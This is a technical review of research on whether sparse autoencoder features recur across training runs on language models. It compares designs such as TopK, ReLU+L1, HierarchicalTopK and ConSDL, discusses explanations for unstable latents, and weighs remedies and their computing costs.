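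Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that BatchTopK needs more training data. ReLU+L1's stability lead over BatchTopK shrinks between 5 and 50 million activations on all three models, from 26 to 18 points on Gemma-2-2B, from 22 to 17 on Pythia-160M and from 17 to 11 on Qwen3-8B. However, the two designs had very different sparsity. Two of the ReLU+L1 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had L0 values of about 900 and 1,300, while *k* was 80 or 160 for BatchTopK. More data may also not close the gap entirely, because ReLU+L1 still led TopK by 29 points after one billion tokens in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment.

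Width is the least tested of these factors. Paulo and Belrose used only TopK in their width sweeps, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU+L1 and BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, but their matching tables don't compare the two widths. An L1 penalty wouldn't necessarily keep the features of a wider dictionary stable. In the example with four subtypes, the two ways of pairing them have the same L1 penalty by symmetry, so two ReLU+L1 runs could still split the concept differently.

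## Which features fail to reappear, and why?

In TopK SAEs, most latents that fail to reappear matter little for reconstruction. Unstable latents fire less often on average than stable ones, and many respond to how a word is spelled. The leading explanation, supported by good but incomplete evidence, is that different runs cover the same region of activation space with different atoms.

### How often do unstable latents fire?

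Song and colleagues grouped the latents of their TopK SAE on Pythia-160M by how often they fire, then averaged the similarity between each group's latents and their matches in another run.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | ±0.280 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | ±0.295 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | ±0.209 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | ±0.157 |
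| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.964 | ±0.087 |

Similarity rises steadily with frequency, which fits the paper's synthetic-data results, where common features received more than their share of latents. The paper reports the same trend for most of the other designs trained.

How often a latent fires is still a weak predictor of its similarity across runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, differences between the five frequency groups account for only about 6% of the variance in similarity, and the rest is variation among latents that fire about equally often. The rarest group contains less than 1% of the latents, so it contributes little to the overall disagreement between runs.

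Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern in their nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. The latents that fired most had counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fired least had none. But many unmatched latents fired more often than latents with counterparts in all eight. Over part of the range, frequency fell as similarity rose.

In the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. An unstable latent with that average rate would fire 1,800 times per million tokens, which falls in the second-highest group of the table above. A few very active latents can raise this average, but rarity alone doesn't explain why latents fail to reappear.

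### What do they respond to?

Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent. They tested whether a model could use the explanation to tell 100 text sequences that activate the latent from 100 that don't. The mean accuracy was 0.72, and latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average.

Many latents found in only one run also scored well. One fired on common words in formal and legal text, such as disclaimers and court documents, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.27 and fired on punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples because they scored high in one run and low in the other, so the examples show that good unmatched latents exist but not that they are typical.

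The unmatched latents that fire often may be harder to explain. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI reported that the latents with the lowest scores fired most often and tended to have low similarity between seeds. EleutherAI suggested that its explanation method might be inadequate for these latents, or that they have no simple meaning.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for systematic differences in the latents' explanations by counting certain words in those that scored above 0.7. The columns group the latents by the share of other runs in which they reappeared.

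| Word in the explanation | Under 5% | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

A typical unstable latent fires on the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, and others fire on punctuation or capital letters. Typical stable latents fire on reflexive pronouns or on phrases such as "so as to". The difference is clear enough that GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy, given only the latents' explanations and another 100 labelled examples, without being told what the labels meant.

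Much of the change happens at the lowest rates of reappearance. Only 220 latents reappeared in 5–10% of runs, but their explanations were already about halfway between the two extremes. The study's "unstable" latents are therefore an unusual group, and their properties may not carry over to the many latents that recur in only some runs.

A good explanation is also weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the latents' explanations could still score highly, but the share of latents that were stable across runs fell sharply. A well-explained latent that appears in only one run could be a real feature that the other runs missed, or a pattern in the text that is present even in an untrained network's activations.

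### What happens when they are removed?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents contribute, using their 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They set the coefficients of *N* randomly chosen stable latents to zero and measured the damage, then did the same for 4*N* unstable latents. They repeated the random selection ten times for each group.

The factor of four compensates for unstable latents firing less often and, usually, less strongly than stable ones. Based on the average frequencies, 4*N* unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often in total as *N* stable ones, so the factor more than compensates for the difference in frequency.

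One measure of damage was the drop in explained variance. The other was how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token with the SAE's incomplete reconstruction inserted at layer 7. Removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance, while removing far fewer stable ones lowered it substantially. The prediction results had the same pattern.

Removing latents also shortens the reconstructed vector, and the change in length alone might affect later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the experiment in which they rescaled each incomplete reconstruction to its original length.

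The unstable latents fired more often in total, so their small effect can't be due to rarity, and each firing must matter less on average. However, the test covers at most about 5% of the stable latents, because *N* can't exceed about 400 with only about 1,600 unstable latents available.

The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the most damaging latents in GPT-2's TopK SAEs are among the least repeatable. But that finding depended on massive activations, which probably had much less weight in Gerasimov and colleagues' data.

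### Different atoms, same subspace

Two runs can learn entirely different atoms and still cover the same part of activation space. Suppose some inputs fill a three-dimensional subspace, and one run learns atoms along its three axes and their opposites. A second run learns

- (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)
- (⅔, ⅔, −⅓)
- (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

and their opposites. These directions are also perpendicular to one another, so either run can rebuild any vector in the subspace from three atoms. Yet no atom in one run has a similarity above 0.67 to any atom in the other. With the usual cutoff of 0.7, the two runs share nothing.

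If this happens in real SAEs, the unstable latents of different runs should point into a common region. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the size of that region by its effective rank. They put the atoms of a group into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the atoms extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If *p*ᵢ is the *i*th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, then

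$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

A group of atoms that extends equally along ten directions has an effective rank of 10. A group that extends along two directions, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, has an effective rank of about 1.4. Larger groups can span more dimensions, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared groups of equal size.

| Share of other runs containing the latent | Effective rank ÷ 768 |
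|---|---|
| 1% or less | 0.59 |
| 5% or less | 0.65 |
| 95% or more | 0.81 |
| 99% or more | 0.80 |

The unstable atoms do occupy fewer dimensions, but the region is still large, at about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768.

To test whether runs share the region, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions of the unstable atoms in one run and measured how well those directions captured the unstable atoms in another. They approximated the other run's atoms well. The comparison is most informative with few directions, because even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture, on average, about 59% of the squared length of any set of atoms.

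In a second, more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the unstable latents of one run from their atoms alone, then applied it to another run, where it worked almost as well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its unstable labels that are correct, was about 0.67 for latents that reappear in at most 10% of runs. Labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable atoms therefore point in recognisable directions that are similar from run to run, even though the individual atoms don't match.

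### The test with twenty features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues then built synthetic data to see whether low-dimensional structure is enough to make latents unstable. The data have 32 dimensions and 100 true features, of which 80 point in unrelated directions and 20 lie in one plane. Each input is the sum of eight features, each with a strength of 1.

TopK SAEs learned the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly, and these features reappeared in nearly every run. The latents matched to the 20 features in the plane resembled the true features less and reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The same difference appeared with other values of *k* and other numbers of shared dimensions.

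However, choosing different atoms within the plane can't be the whole reason. A similarity threshold of 0.7 accepts any atom within about 46 degrees on either side, which covers a quarter of the circle. If another run had 20 atoms scattered at random in the plane, a given atom would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding no match, so nearly every latent would have one. Many of the learned latents must therefore point partly out of the plane or bunch together within it. The explanation works better for real SAEs, because two random directions in a 450-dimensional region almost never have a similarity near 0.7.

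The SAEs also missed features that could be recovered from the data. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. If the SAE represents the ordinary features correctly, what remains is close to one of the 20 true features. They sorted these remainders into 20 clusters and used the cluster centres as new atoms, which were much closer to the true features than the SAE's had been. This method requires knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the new atoms didn't improve reconstruction. Still, the result suggests that the failure is partly due to the SAE's training, since the information was in the data.

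Gerasimov and colleagues concede that their results don't prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

A region can have no preferred atoms because the concept itself varies continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such concepts in Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They use "manifold" to mean a smooth curve or surface with few dimensions, which may be bent. The model's activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures, years and colours also form smooth shapes. Moving an activation along the path from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

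An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. It can use a small fixed group of atoms whose combinations can represent every point, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, or it can tile the manifold, with each atom covering one part. They argue that many bases or tilings can represent the same manifold equally well, so different seeds may produce different dictionaries. For example, when tiling the days of the week, one run's atoms might centre on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and another's on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday.

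Such runs are less likely to count as disagreeing when they tile the manifold more finely. With three evenly spaced atoms on a circle around the origin, an atom can be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in another run, a similarity of 0.5. With twelve, the angle is at most 15 degrees and the similarity at least 0.97. Tiling can therefore explain missing matches only where the tiles are wide, or where the manifold has enough dimensions to leave gaps between them.

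Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs, including TopK and ReLU+L1, and found that none achieved compact capture, since reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions. On the years manifold, some latents followed the last digit, firing once every ten years, while others followed the decade. They call this mixture of overlapping, partly redundant latents dilution. In their synthetic data, with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, TopK SAEs captured manifolds best near *k* = 4 and became diluted at higher values. This fits the finding that raising *k* lowers stability.

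The link between manifolds and differences across seeds has not been tested directly, because the main experiments by Bhalla and colleagues examine how individual SAEs cover a manifold and don't compare runs. Manifolds alone also can't explain why TopK is less stable than ReLU+L1, since both designs break them up. The unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly concern spelling, which is not among the concepts Bhalla and colleagues mapped.

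If two runs tile the same manifold differently, their groups of latents for that manifold should span the same subspace, even where no individual atoms match. Comparing these groups between runs would test this directly. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents could be grouped by manifold using statistics on which ones fire together or avoid firing together, but not using the similarity of their atoms.

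### Crowded latents are more stable

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents with many close neighbours are more stable. They had expected these latents to be less stable, as the subspace explanation suggests, because a run could rearrange them without losing much. They measure a latent's crowding as the average cosine similarity between its atom and the ten nearest atoms in the same SAE, which requires only one run.

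Lim and colleagues trained nine TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, with three seeds for each of three values of *k*. They counted a latent as stable if both other runs with the same *k* had an atom that met the 0.7 cutoff, and unstable if neither did. They excluded latents that matched in only one of the other runs and those that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. They then tried to predict whether a latent was stable or unstable from six statistics of a single run.

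The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The results below are for *k* = 64, averaged over the three seeds.

| Statistic | AUROC alone |
|---|---|
| Crowding | 0.816 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the latent is removed | 0.802 |
| Average coefficient when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder row | 0.614 |
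| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

In the second row, the latents that matter more for reconstruction again reappear, which supports the masking experiment with a different model and method. Frequency does not improve the prediction once the other five statistics are known. On GPT-2, frequency alone scores about 0.49, no better than guessing, even though Gerasimov and colleagues found a large difference in average frequency there. Excluding the rarest latents may have removed those for which frequency matters most.

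Prediction worked about as well at *k* = 128, with an AUROC of 0.863 for all six statistics, but the AUROC fell to 0.708 at *k* = 256, where the number of active latents is half the number of model dimensions. About 69% of the latents at *k* = 256 were dead, and only 16% of the live ones were stable.

Lim and colleagues tested whether crowding predicts stability only because a latent in a dense region is more likely to have some atom nearby in any other run. They correlated the coefficients of matched latents on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best. Agreement was highest for the most crowded latents, so these matches are real counterparts.

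The check covered only stable latents, so its result doesn't refute the subspace explanation for unstable ones. The two findings are also geometrically compatible, because effective rank describes how many dimensions a whole group of atoms occupies, while crowding describes an atom's immediate surroundings. Unstable atoms could spread thinly over a smaller region while stable ones form tight clusters across a larger one. Lim and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that crowded regions hold important concepts that many latents represent in every run, and that isolated latents may be accidents of initialization.

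Crowding is still the best single predictor on GPT-2, but it is less informative there, scoring 0.698 alone. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that using the same data order across runs probably makes the runs easier to match, and that latents which fire together may still play different roles in the model's computation.

### Would the same explanations hold for ReLU+L1?

The masking experiment, the effective rank measurements, the test with features in a plane and the crowding study used only TopK SAEs. So did Paulo and Belrose's analysis of unmatched latents.

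Repeating the geometric analysis for ReLU+L1 would be difficult because only about 50 latents in the GPT-2 SAE were unstable. Researchers would have to study the roughly 3,000 latents that reappear in some runs but not in nearly all instead.

An easier test would be to apply the classifier for unstable atoms to a ReLU+L1 dictionary and count the atoms that point into the region where TopK runs disagree. If there are many and they match across seeds, the L1 penalty probably determines which atoms are used there. If there are few, ReLU+L1 may be stable partly because it leaves that region out.

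## Which design changes make features more repeatable, and what do they cost?

Training a TopK dictionary to work at many sparsity levels at once raises the stable share of latents on GPT-2 from 52% to 72%, while lowering explained variance by only 0.016. Replacing the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input takes about ten times as much computation and, on Pythia-160M, barely improves on an ordinary ReLU+L1 SAE. Pooling latents from several runs preserves reconstruction but requires training all of those runs.

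### Constraining the dictionary

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision models, restrict each atom to the convex hull of the data, so every atom is a weighted average of real activations. The method first clusters the activations, then builds each atom from the cluster centres.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, every input lay in the positive quadrant, so this rule would exclude the atoms that tilt outward. It would still allow the diagonal atom, which merges the two true features. The rule can also exclude a true feature that never occurs without others, because no average of activations points exactly along that feature.

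Other groups have had trouble using the method. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from it on text activations. Choi and colleagues couldn't find settings that gave stable results, although two of their four models were vision models. Both groups left it out of their comparisons, so its benefit for language models remains unknown.

iSAE, the TopK variant from the synthetic tests, discourages dictionaries in which different sparse codes give nearly the same reconstruction. Across the four models that Choi and colleagues tested, matched iSAE atoms had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for TopK. But their coefficients had a correlation of only 0.43, compared with 0.69. The atoms became slightly more repeatable, while the inputs on which they fire became much less so.

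A simpler constraint is to penalize the SAE's weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each weight, to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The penalty increased the fraction of features shared across three seeds and roughly doubled the success rate of steering the model with latents. The average score of automatic explanations hardly changed. On the MNIST handwritten digits, consistency improved most when they also initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and kept the atoms at unit length.

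If all atoms have unit length, the sum of the squared decoder weights is constant, so only the encoder part of an L2 penalty has any effect. Shorter encoder rows give smaller pre-activations, and therefore smaller coefficients. The penalty may then work partly like L1, by favoring atoms that align more closely with the data and so need smaller coefficients.

### Ordering or grouping the latents

HierarchicalTopK trains the dictionary to reconstruct each input from the few largest coefficients as well as from all *k*, without adding a penalty on coefficients or weights. The atoms that would cancel another atom's unwanted part are therefore sometimes missing from the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this improves stability, as predicted earlier. With 64 active latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, 72% of HierarchicalTopK's latents were stable and 3% unstable, compared with 52% and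 10% for TopK.

HierarchicalTopK had an explained variance of 0.876, compared with 0.892 for TopK. Lowering *k* also makes latents more stable but reconstruction worse, so HierarchicalTopK should be compared with a TopK SAE that has the same explained variance. Interpolating between the TopK results at *k* = 32 and *k* = 48 gives about 58% stable latents at 0.876. HierarchicalTopK's percentage is still about 14 points higher.

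HierarchicalTopK also compares well with ReLU+L1. At an explained variance of 0.876, about 72% of its latents are stable, with an L0 of 64. Linear extrapolation from the two ReLU+L1 settings gives about the same stability at that explained variance, but with an L0 of about 116. This comparison uses only one HierarchicalTopK setting at one layer, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, HierarchicalTopK provides most of L1's stability advantage without shrinkage.

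Another approach is to order the latents. In *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) do this by training increasingly large initial groups of latents to reconstruct the activation. Gerasimov and colleagues say this improves consistency by removing some of the freedom to permute latents. Removing that freedom can raise a matching score only if it also changes the directions the SAE learns.

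Matryoshka SAEs impose a similar order, but their matched atoms were the least similar of any design in Choi and colleagues' tests, averaging 0.53 across the four models compared with 0.73 for TopK. This may be because the first group has too few latents for the data, so different runs merge different concepts. HierarchicalTopK avoids this problem because it limits how many latents fire but always selects them from the whole dictionary.

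Chen and colleagues group latents by how often they should fire. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, uses ten groups with target frequencies spaced from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%. Gradient descent trains the weights, but a separate rule sets each latent's bias, usually every 50 steps:

- If the latent fires more often than its target, the rule lowers its bias by a fraction of its largest recent pre-activation.
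- If the latent fires on fewer than one input in a million, the rule raises its bias by a fraction of the group's average largest pre-activation.

The rule reduces overuse of latents and revives dead ones without a sparsity penalty. In theory and in synthetic tests, each latent mostly learns features that occur at close to its target frequency. This could help different runs learn the same features, because rare features get their own latents instead of competing with common ones.

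On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 66,000 latents, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity and better than an L1 SAE. It also needed little tuning, as long as the highest target was at least 10% and there were ten or more groups.

Chen and colleagues included L1 in their stability comparison only for the top-ranked latents. They trained three runs with each method and compared the top 0.3% and 0.05% of latents (about 200 and 33), ranked either by largest activation or by how many standard deviations that activation was above the latent's own average. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than TopK in all four comparisons, but L1 was more consistent than both in three of them. All the SAEs used JumpReLU activations, so the L1 baseline wasn't quite the usual ReLU+L1 design. Among latents in general, a larger share had a similarity above 0.9 across runs with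 Group Bias Adaptation than with TopK. Group Bias Adaptation therefore seems to improve on TopK without losing reconstruction.

### Changing the loss or the data

Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, perhaps because they lie in directions where the activations vary little. If the activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, an SAE that ignores the second leaves only about 1% of the variance unexplained, so the training loss barely affects which atoms the SAE uses there.

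Whitening rescales the activations to have equal variance in all directions, which would raise that loss to 50%. To test intermediate amounts of rescaling, Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the reconstruction loss

$$(\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x})^{\top}(\Sigma+\rho I)^{-\alpha}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and ρ is a constant that prevents division by very small variances. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and setting it to 1 gives nearly full whitening. A higher α could reduce the share of unstable latents, but it lowered explained variance substantially.

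Explained variance drops partly because it counts errors in the original units, while the modified loss is designed to give large-variance directions less weight. Measuring how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions would give a better idea of how much whitening harms them in practice.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) reported that SAEs were more stable across seeds when trained on text generated by the language model itself rather than on outside text. They argued that outside text can be unlike anything the model learned from.

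### Replacing the encoder

Choi and colleagues use Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), the encoder-free method from their synthetic tests, to avoid the amortisation gap. Each training step has four parts.

1. With the dictionary fixed, ConSDL searches for the non-negative coefficients **a** that minimise ½‖**x** − *W*_dec **a** − **b**_dec‖² + λ∑*a*ᵢ. It runs 30 iterations of an algorithm called FISTA. Each iteration adjusts the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a fixed amount from all of them, and sets any negative ones to zero.
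2. It keeps the same active latents, drops the L1 penalty, and refits their coefficients for reconstruction alone. This corrects the shrinkage from the first part.
3. For each active atom, it finds the most similar atom that is active on the same input. If their similarity exceeds a set margin, it adds a penalty that pushes them apart.
4. It updates the atoms and the decoder offset while holding the coefficients fixed, then returns every atom to unit length.

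The pair of outward-tilted atoms from earlier shows how this can remove a source of disagreement. With a tilt of 15 degrees, reconstructing the input (1, 0) exactly takes coefficients of about 1.115 and 0.299. If λ is 0.2, the first part sets the smaller coefficient to zero. Refitting the larger one leaves a squared error of 0.067, and the update then turns its atom towards (1, 0). If λ is 0.1, both latents stay active, refitting makes the reconstruction exact, and this input doesn't turn either atom. The L1 penalty therefore still influences the dictionary through its effect on which latents are active.

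Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two vision models and two language models. They used widths of 4, 8 and 16 times the activation dimension and target L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. They ran each of the 36 combinations with three seeds, which controlled both the starting weights and the data order. The table averages over widths and sparsity levels. An atom is usable if it is neither dead nor a near-copy of another atom.

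| Design | Decoder similarity, all models | Coefficient correlation, all models | Coefficient correlation, Pythia-160M | Coefficient correlation, GPT-2 | Usable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU+L1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 76% |
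| iSAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 100% |

The paper's headline gains are 17.6% in decoder similarity and 35.9% in coefficient correlation over the average of the six baselines, which include some weak designs. Compared with the best baseline for each model and score, the gains are 1.9% and 13.3%.

The benefit also depends heavily on the model. ConSDL raised the best coefficient correlation by 17% on CLIP, a vision model, and by about 10% on GPT-2. On Pythia-160M, the gain was 1%, and ConSDL's decoder similarity was slightly lower than the best baseline's.

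Choi and colleagues tuned the penalty weights for ConSDL and ReLU+L1. Among settings with an L0 within 15% of the target, they chose the one with the highest product of decoder similarity and usable atoms. They couldn't tune TopK this way because *k* fixed its L0, so ConSDL's comparison with ReLU+L1 is fairer than its comparison with TopK.

### Which part of ConSDL improves stability?

To separate the effects of refitting and the similarity penalty, Choi and colleagues trained versions with and without each. The results below are for Pythia-160M, with 12,288 latents and an L0 between 108 and 133.

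| Version | Decoder similarity | Coefficient correlation | Explained variance | Near-copies | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitting | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 3,191 | 0 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 239 | 8,652 |
| With both | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

On Pythia, removing the encoder without refitting meant that the method needed a much larger λ to reach the same sparsity, and about 80% of latents died. Refitting fixed these problems. On CLIP, sparse coding without refitting had no dead latents and reached a decoder similarity of 0.84, so how much refitting matters depends on the model.

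The version with refitting alone seems more stable than the full method, but near-copies inflate its score. If two runs each contain five copies of an easily learned direction, matching counts five good pairs instead of one. Choi and colleagues removed atoms that were more than 0.6 similar to another atom, which discarded 29% of the Pythia dictionary. Decoder similarity then fell from 0.84 to 0.79, below the full method's 0.81. On CLIP, the same correction removed 41% of atoms and lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.78, the same as the full method's. The similarity penalty therefore removes redundant atoms without making the remaining ones less repeatable.

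Matching Pursuit had the same problem in the main comparison. Its decoder similarity was nearly as high as ConSDL's, but almost a quarter of its atoms were dead or near-copies.

### The computing cost

Training a Pythia dictionary with 12,288 latents on an H100 GPU took 10.45 microseconds per activation with ConSDL, 1.05 with TopK and 0.97 with ReLU+L1. For the 500 million tokens in each language-model run, that is about 87 minutes with ConSDL and nine with TopK, excluding the time needed to run the language model. The FISTA search takes about 70% of ConSDL's training time, and refitting takes about 16%.

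The computing demands of training are manageable at this scale. Those of using the dictionary may matter more, because ConSDL has to repeat its search for every new activation. Each search took 8.22 microseconds, 22 times as long as TopK and almost 60 times as long as ReLU+L1. Choi and colleagues didn't test language models with billions of parameters, where both the dictionary and the activation vectors would be larger.

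### Combining several runs

An early method used agreement between runs as part of the training loss. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several TopK SAEs in parallel and added the penalty

$$\alpha\,\big(1-\overline{\text{MMCS}}\big),$$

where the bar denotes the average over all pairs of SAEs. They called the method mutual feature regularisation. It also restarts an SAE from new weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

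A test on synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions motivated the method. Atoms that had a close match in a second run tended to be closer to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625 between the two similarities. On GPT-2, the method lowered reconstruction loss by up to 21%, although those SAEs were trained on only two million tokens. In the synthetic test, the restarts seem to have mattered more than the agreement penalty, since adding the penalty changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%.

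Agreement within such a group is weak evidence of repeatability, because the SAEs directly influence one another. A proper test would be to train two separate groups from different seeds and compare an SAE from one group with one from the other.

Ensembling keeps the runs independent and combines them afterwards. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. One of them, naive bagging, joins all the dictionaries together. A latent with a 30% chance of appearing in any one run has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of eight. But the combined dictionary is eight times as wide, contains many near-copies, and still includes the latents that appeared in only one run.

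Gerasimov and colleagues avoid the extra width by keeping only latents that recur. They pool the latents from all runs one at a time, skipping any whose similarity to one already in the pool is 0.7 or more. They then estimate how often each pooled latent reappears, initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most repeatable ones, and train it for about two million more tokens.

The new SAE reached nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least repeatable latents did worse than one trained from random weights when both were trained for two million tokens. Even with only four source runs, most of the selected latents recur often.

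The pool doesn't contain enough stable latents to fill a dictionary of 16,384. An ordinary run has only about 8,600, and the other runs contain mostly the same ones, so nearly half of the dictionary consists of latents that recur less often. In one example, the least repeatable latents selected had a reappearance probability of about 0.3.

The extra training also made some latents less repeatable, so training on reconstruction loss can move atoms away from directions found in other runs. This fits the idea that the less stable directions still help reconstruction, even if each contributes little.

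The main drawback is the number of training runs. Training ten source SAEs on a billion tokens each takes ten billion tokens. In the earlier experiment on training length, training a single SAE on that many tokens lowered the share of unstable features by only about two percentage points, so several shorter runs look like a better use of a large token budget.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability by checking whether the new SAE's latents recur in ordinary runs, which is close to the rule used to select those latents. Building two pools from separate sets of runs and comparing the resulting dictionaries would test more directly whether two labs could obtain the same dictionary this way.

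### Better features or fewer choices?

A method can make runs agree by finding features that ordinary SAEs miss, or by ruling out all but one of several equally good dictionaries. An L1 penalty can rule out the alternatives, and some of the methods that improve repeatability include one. ConSDL uses an L1 penalty to select active latents, and an L2 penalty on the encoder may have a similar effect. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their JumpReLU SAEs also include an L1-style term. The original JumpReLU design penalises only the number of active latents, so this difference may explain why JumpReLU was clearly more stable than TopK in their study but usually not in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. HierarchicalTopK, Group Bias Adaptation and pooling have no L1-style penalty, which suggests that latents can be made more repeatable without one.

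The best evidence that a design change finds additional features comes from ConSDL on CLIP. With a dictionary of 12,288 atoms, ConSDL learned about 9,000 repeatable ones, compared with about 4,000 for ReLU+L1. Where the ReLU+L1 SAE had one atom for beer bottles, ConSDL had separate atoms for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The similarities between these atoms were only about 0.5, so they weren't near-copies.

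More repeatable features weren't clearly more useful. Choi and colleagues tested how well the one or five most informative latents could classify text in 113 tasks. On Pythia-160M at the largest width, the single best latent had an average AUROC of 0.73 for ConSDL, 0.72 for TopK and 0.70 for ReLU+L1. With five latents, TopK scored 0.80 and the other two scored 0.78.

Pooling gave similarly mixed results in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests. The average score of automatic explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the score for classification from a single latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673. But on two tests of whether switching off chosen latents removes a particular concept, scores fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. Jedryszek and Crook's steering result is the largest practical gain from any of these methods, and it comes from one small language model.

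The studies also kept different things equal and scored different sets of latents, so their gains can't be ranked against one another.

| Remedy | Compared with | Kept equal | What the stability score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HierarchicalTopK | TopK | width, 64 active latents | all latents, by how often they reappear |
| Group Bias Adaptation | TopK and L1 | width | the top 0.3% or less of latents against L1, latents in general against TopK |
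| ConSDL | six SAE designs | width, L0 within 15% | all atoms, including coefficients |
| Pooled latents | TopK | width | all latents, by how often they reappear in ordinary runs |

For language models, the most useful missing experiment would compare HierarchicalTopK, ConSDL and ReLU+L1 at the same width and explained variance. Choi and colleagues didn't test HierarchicalTopK, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test ConSDL. Even if the two methods' features proved equally repeatable, HierarchicalTopK would be the better choice for processing large amounts of text because it keeps the ordinary one-pass encoder.

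## Does a repeatable feature set mean a correct one?

Two runs may learn the same dictionary and both be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes. If a language model has one correct set of features, SAEs that recovered it would agree with one another. How strongly agreement between runs supports correctness therefore depends on whether such a set exists and on whether different runs make different mistakes.

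### A useful decomposition or the model's own list?

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a network has one objective decomposition into features that an SAE can uncover, as the more ambitious uses of SAEs assume. They concluded that an SAE's features are better seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. On this view, there are many useful ways to divide the space into categories, and each category can be divided further. Their best evidence is that some latents with no match in another run still have good explanations. The low overlap between runs is weaker evidence because poor training might explain it. If each run misses features that a person would want included, no single run can provide the complete decomposition.

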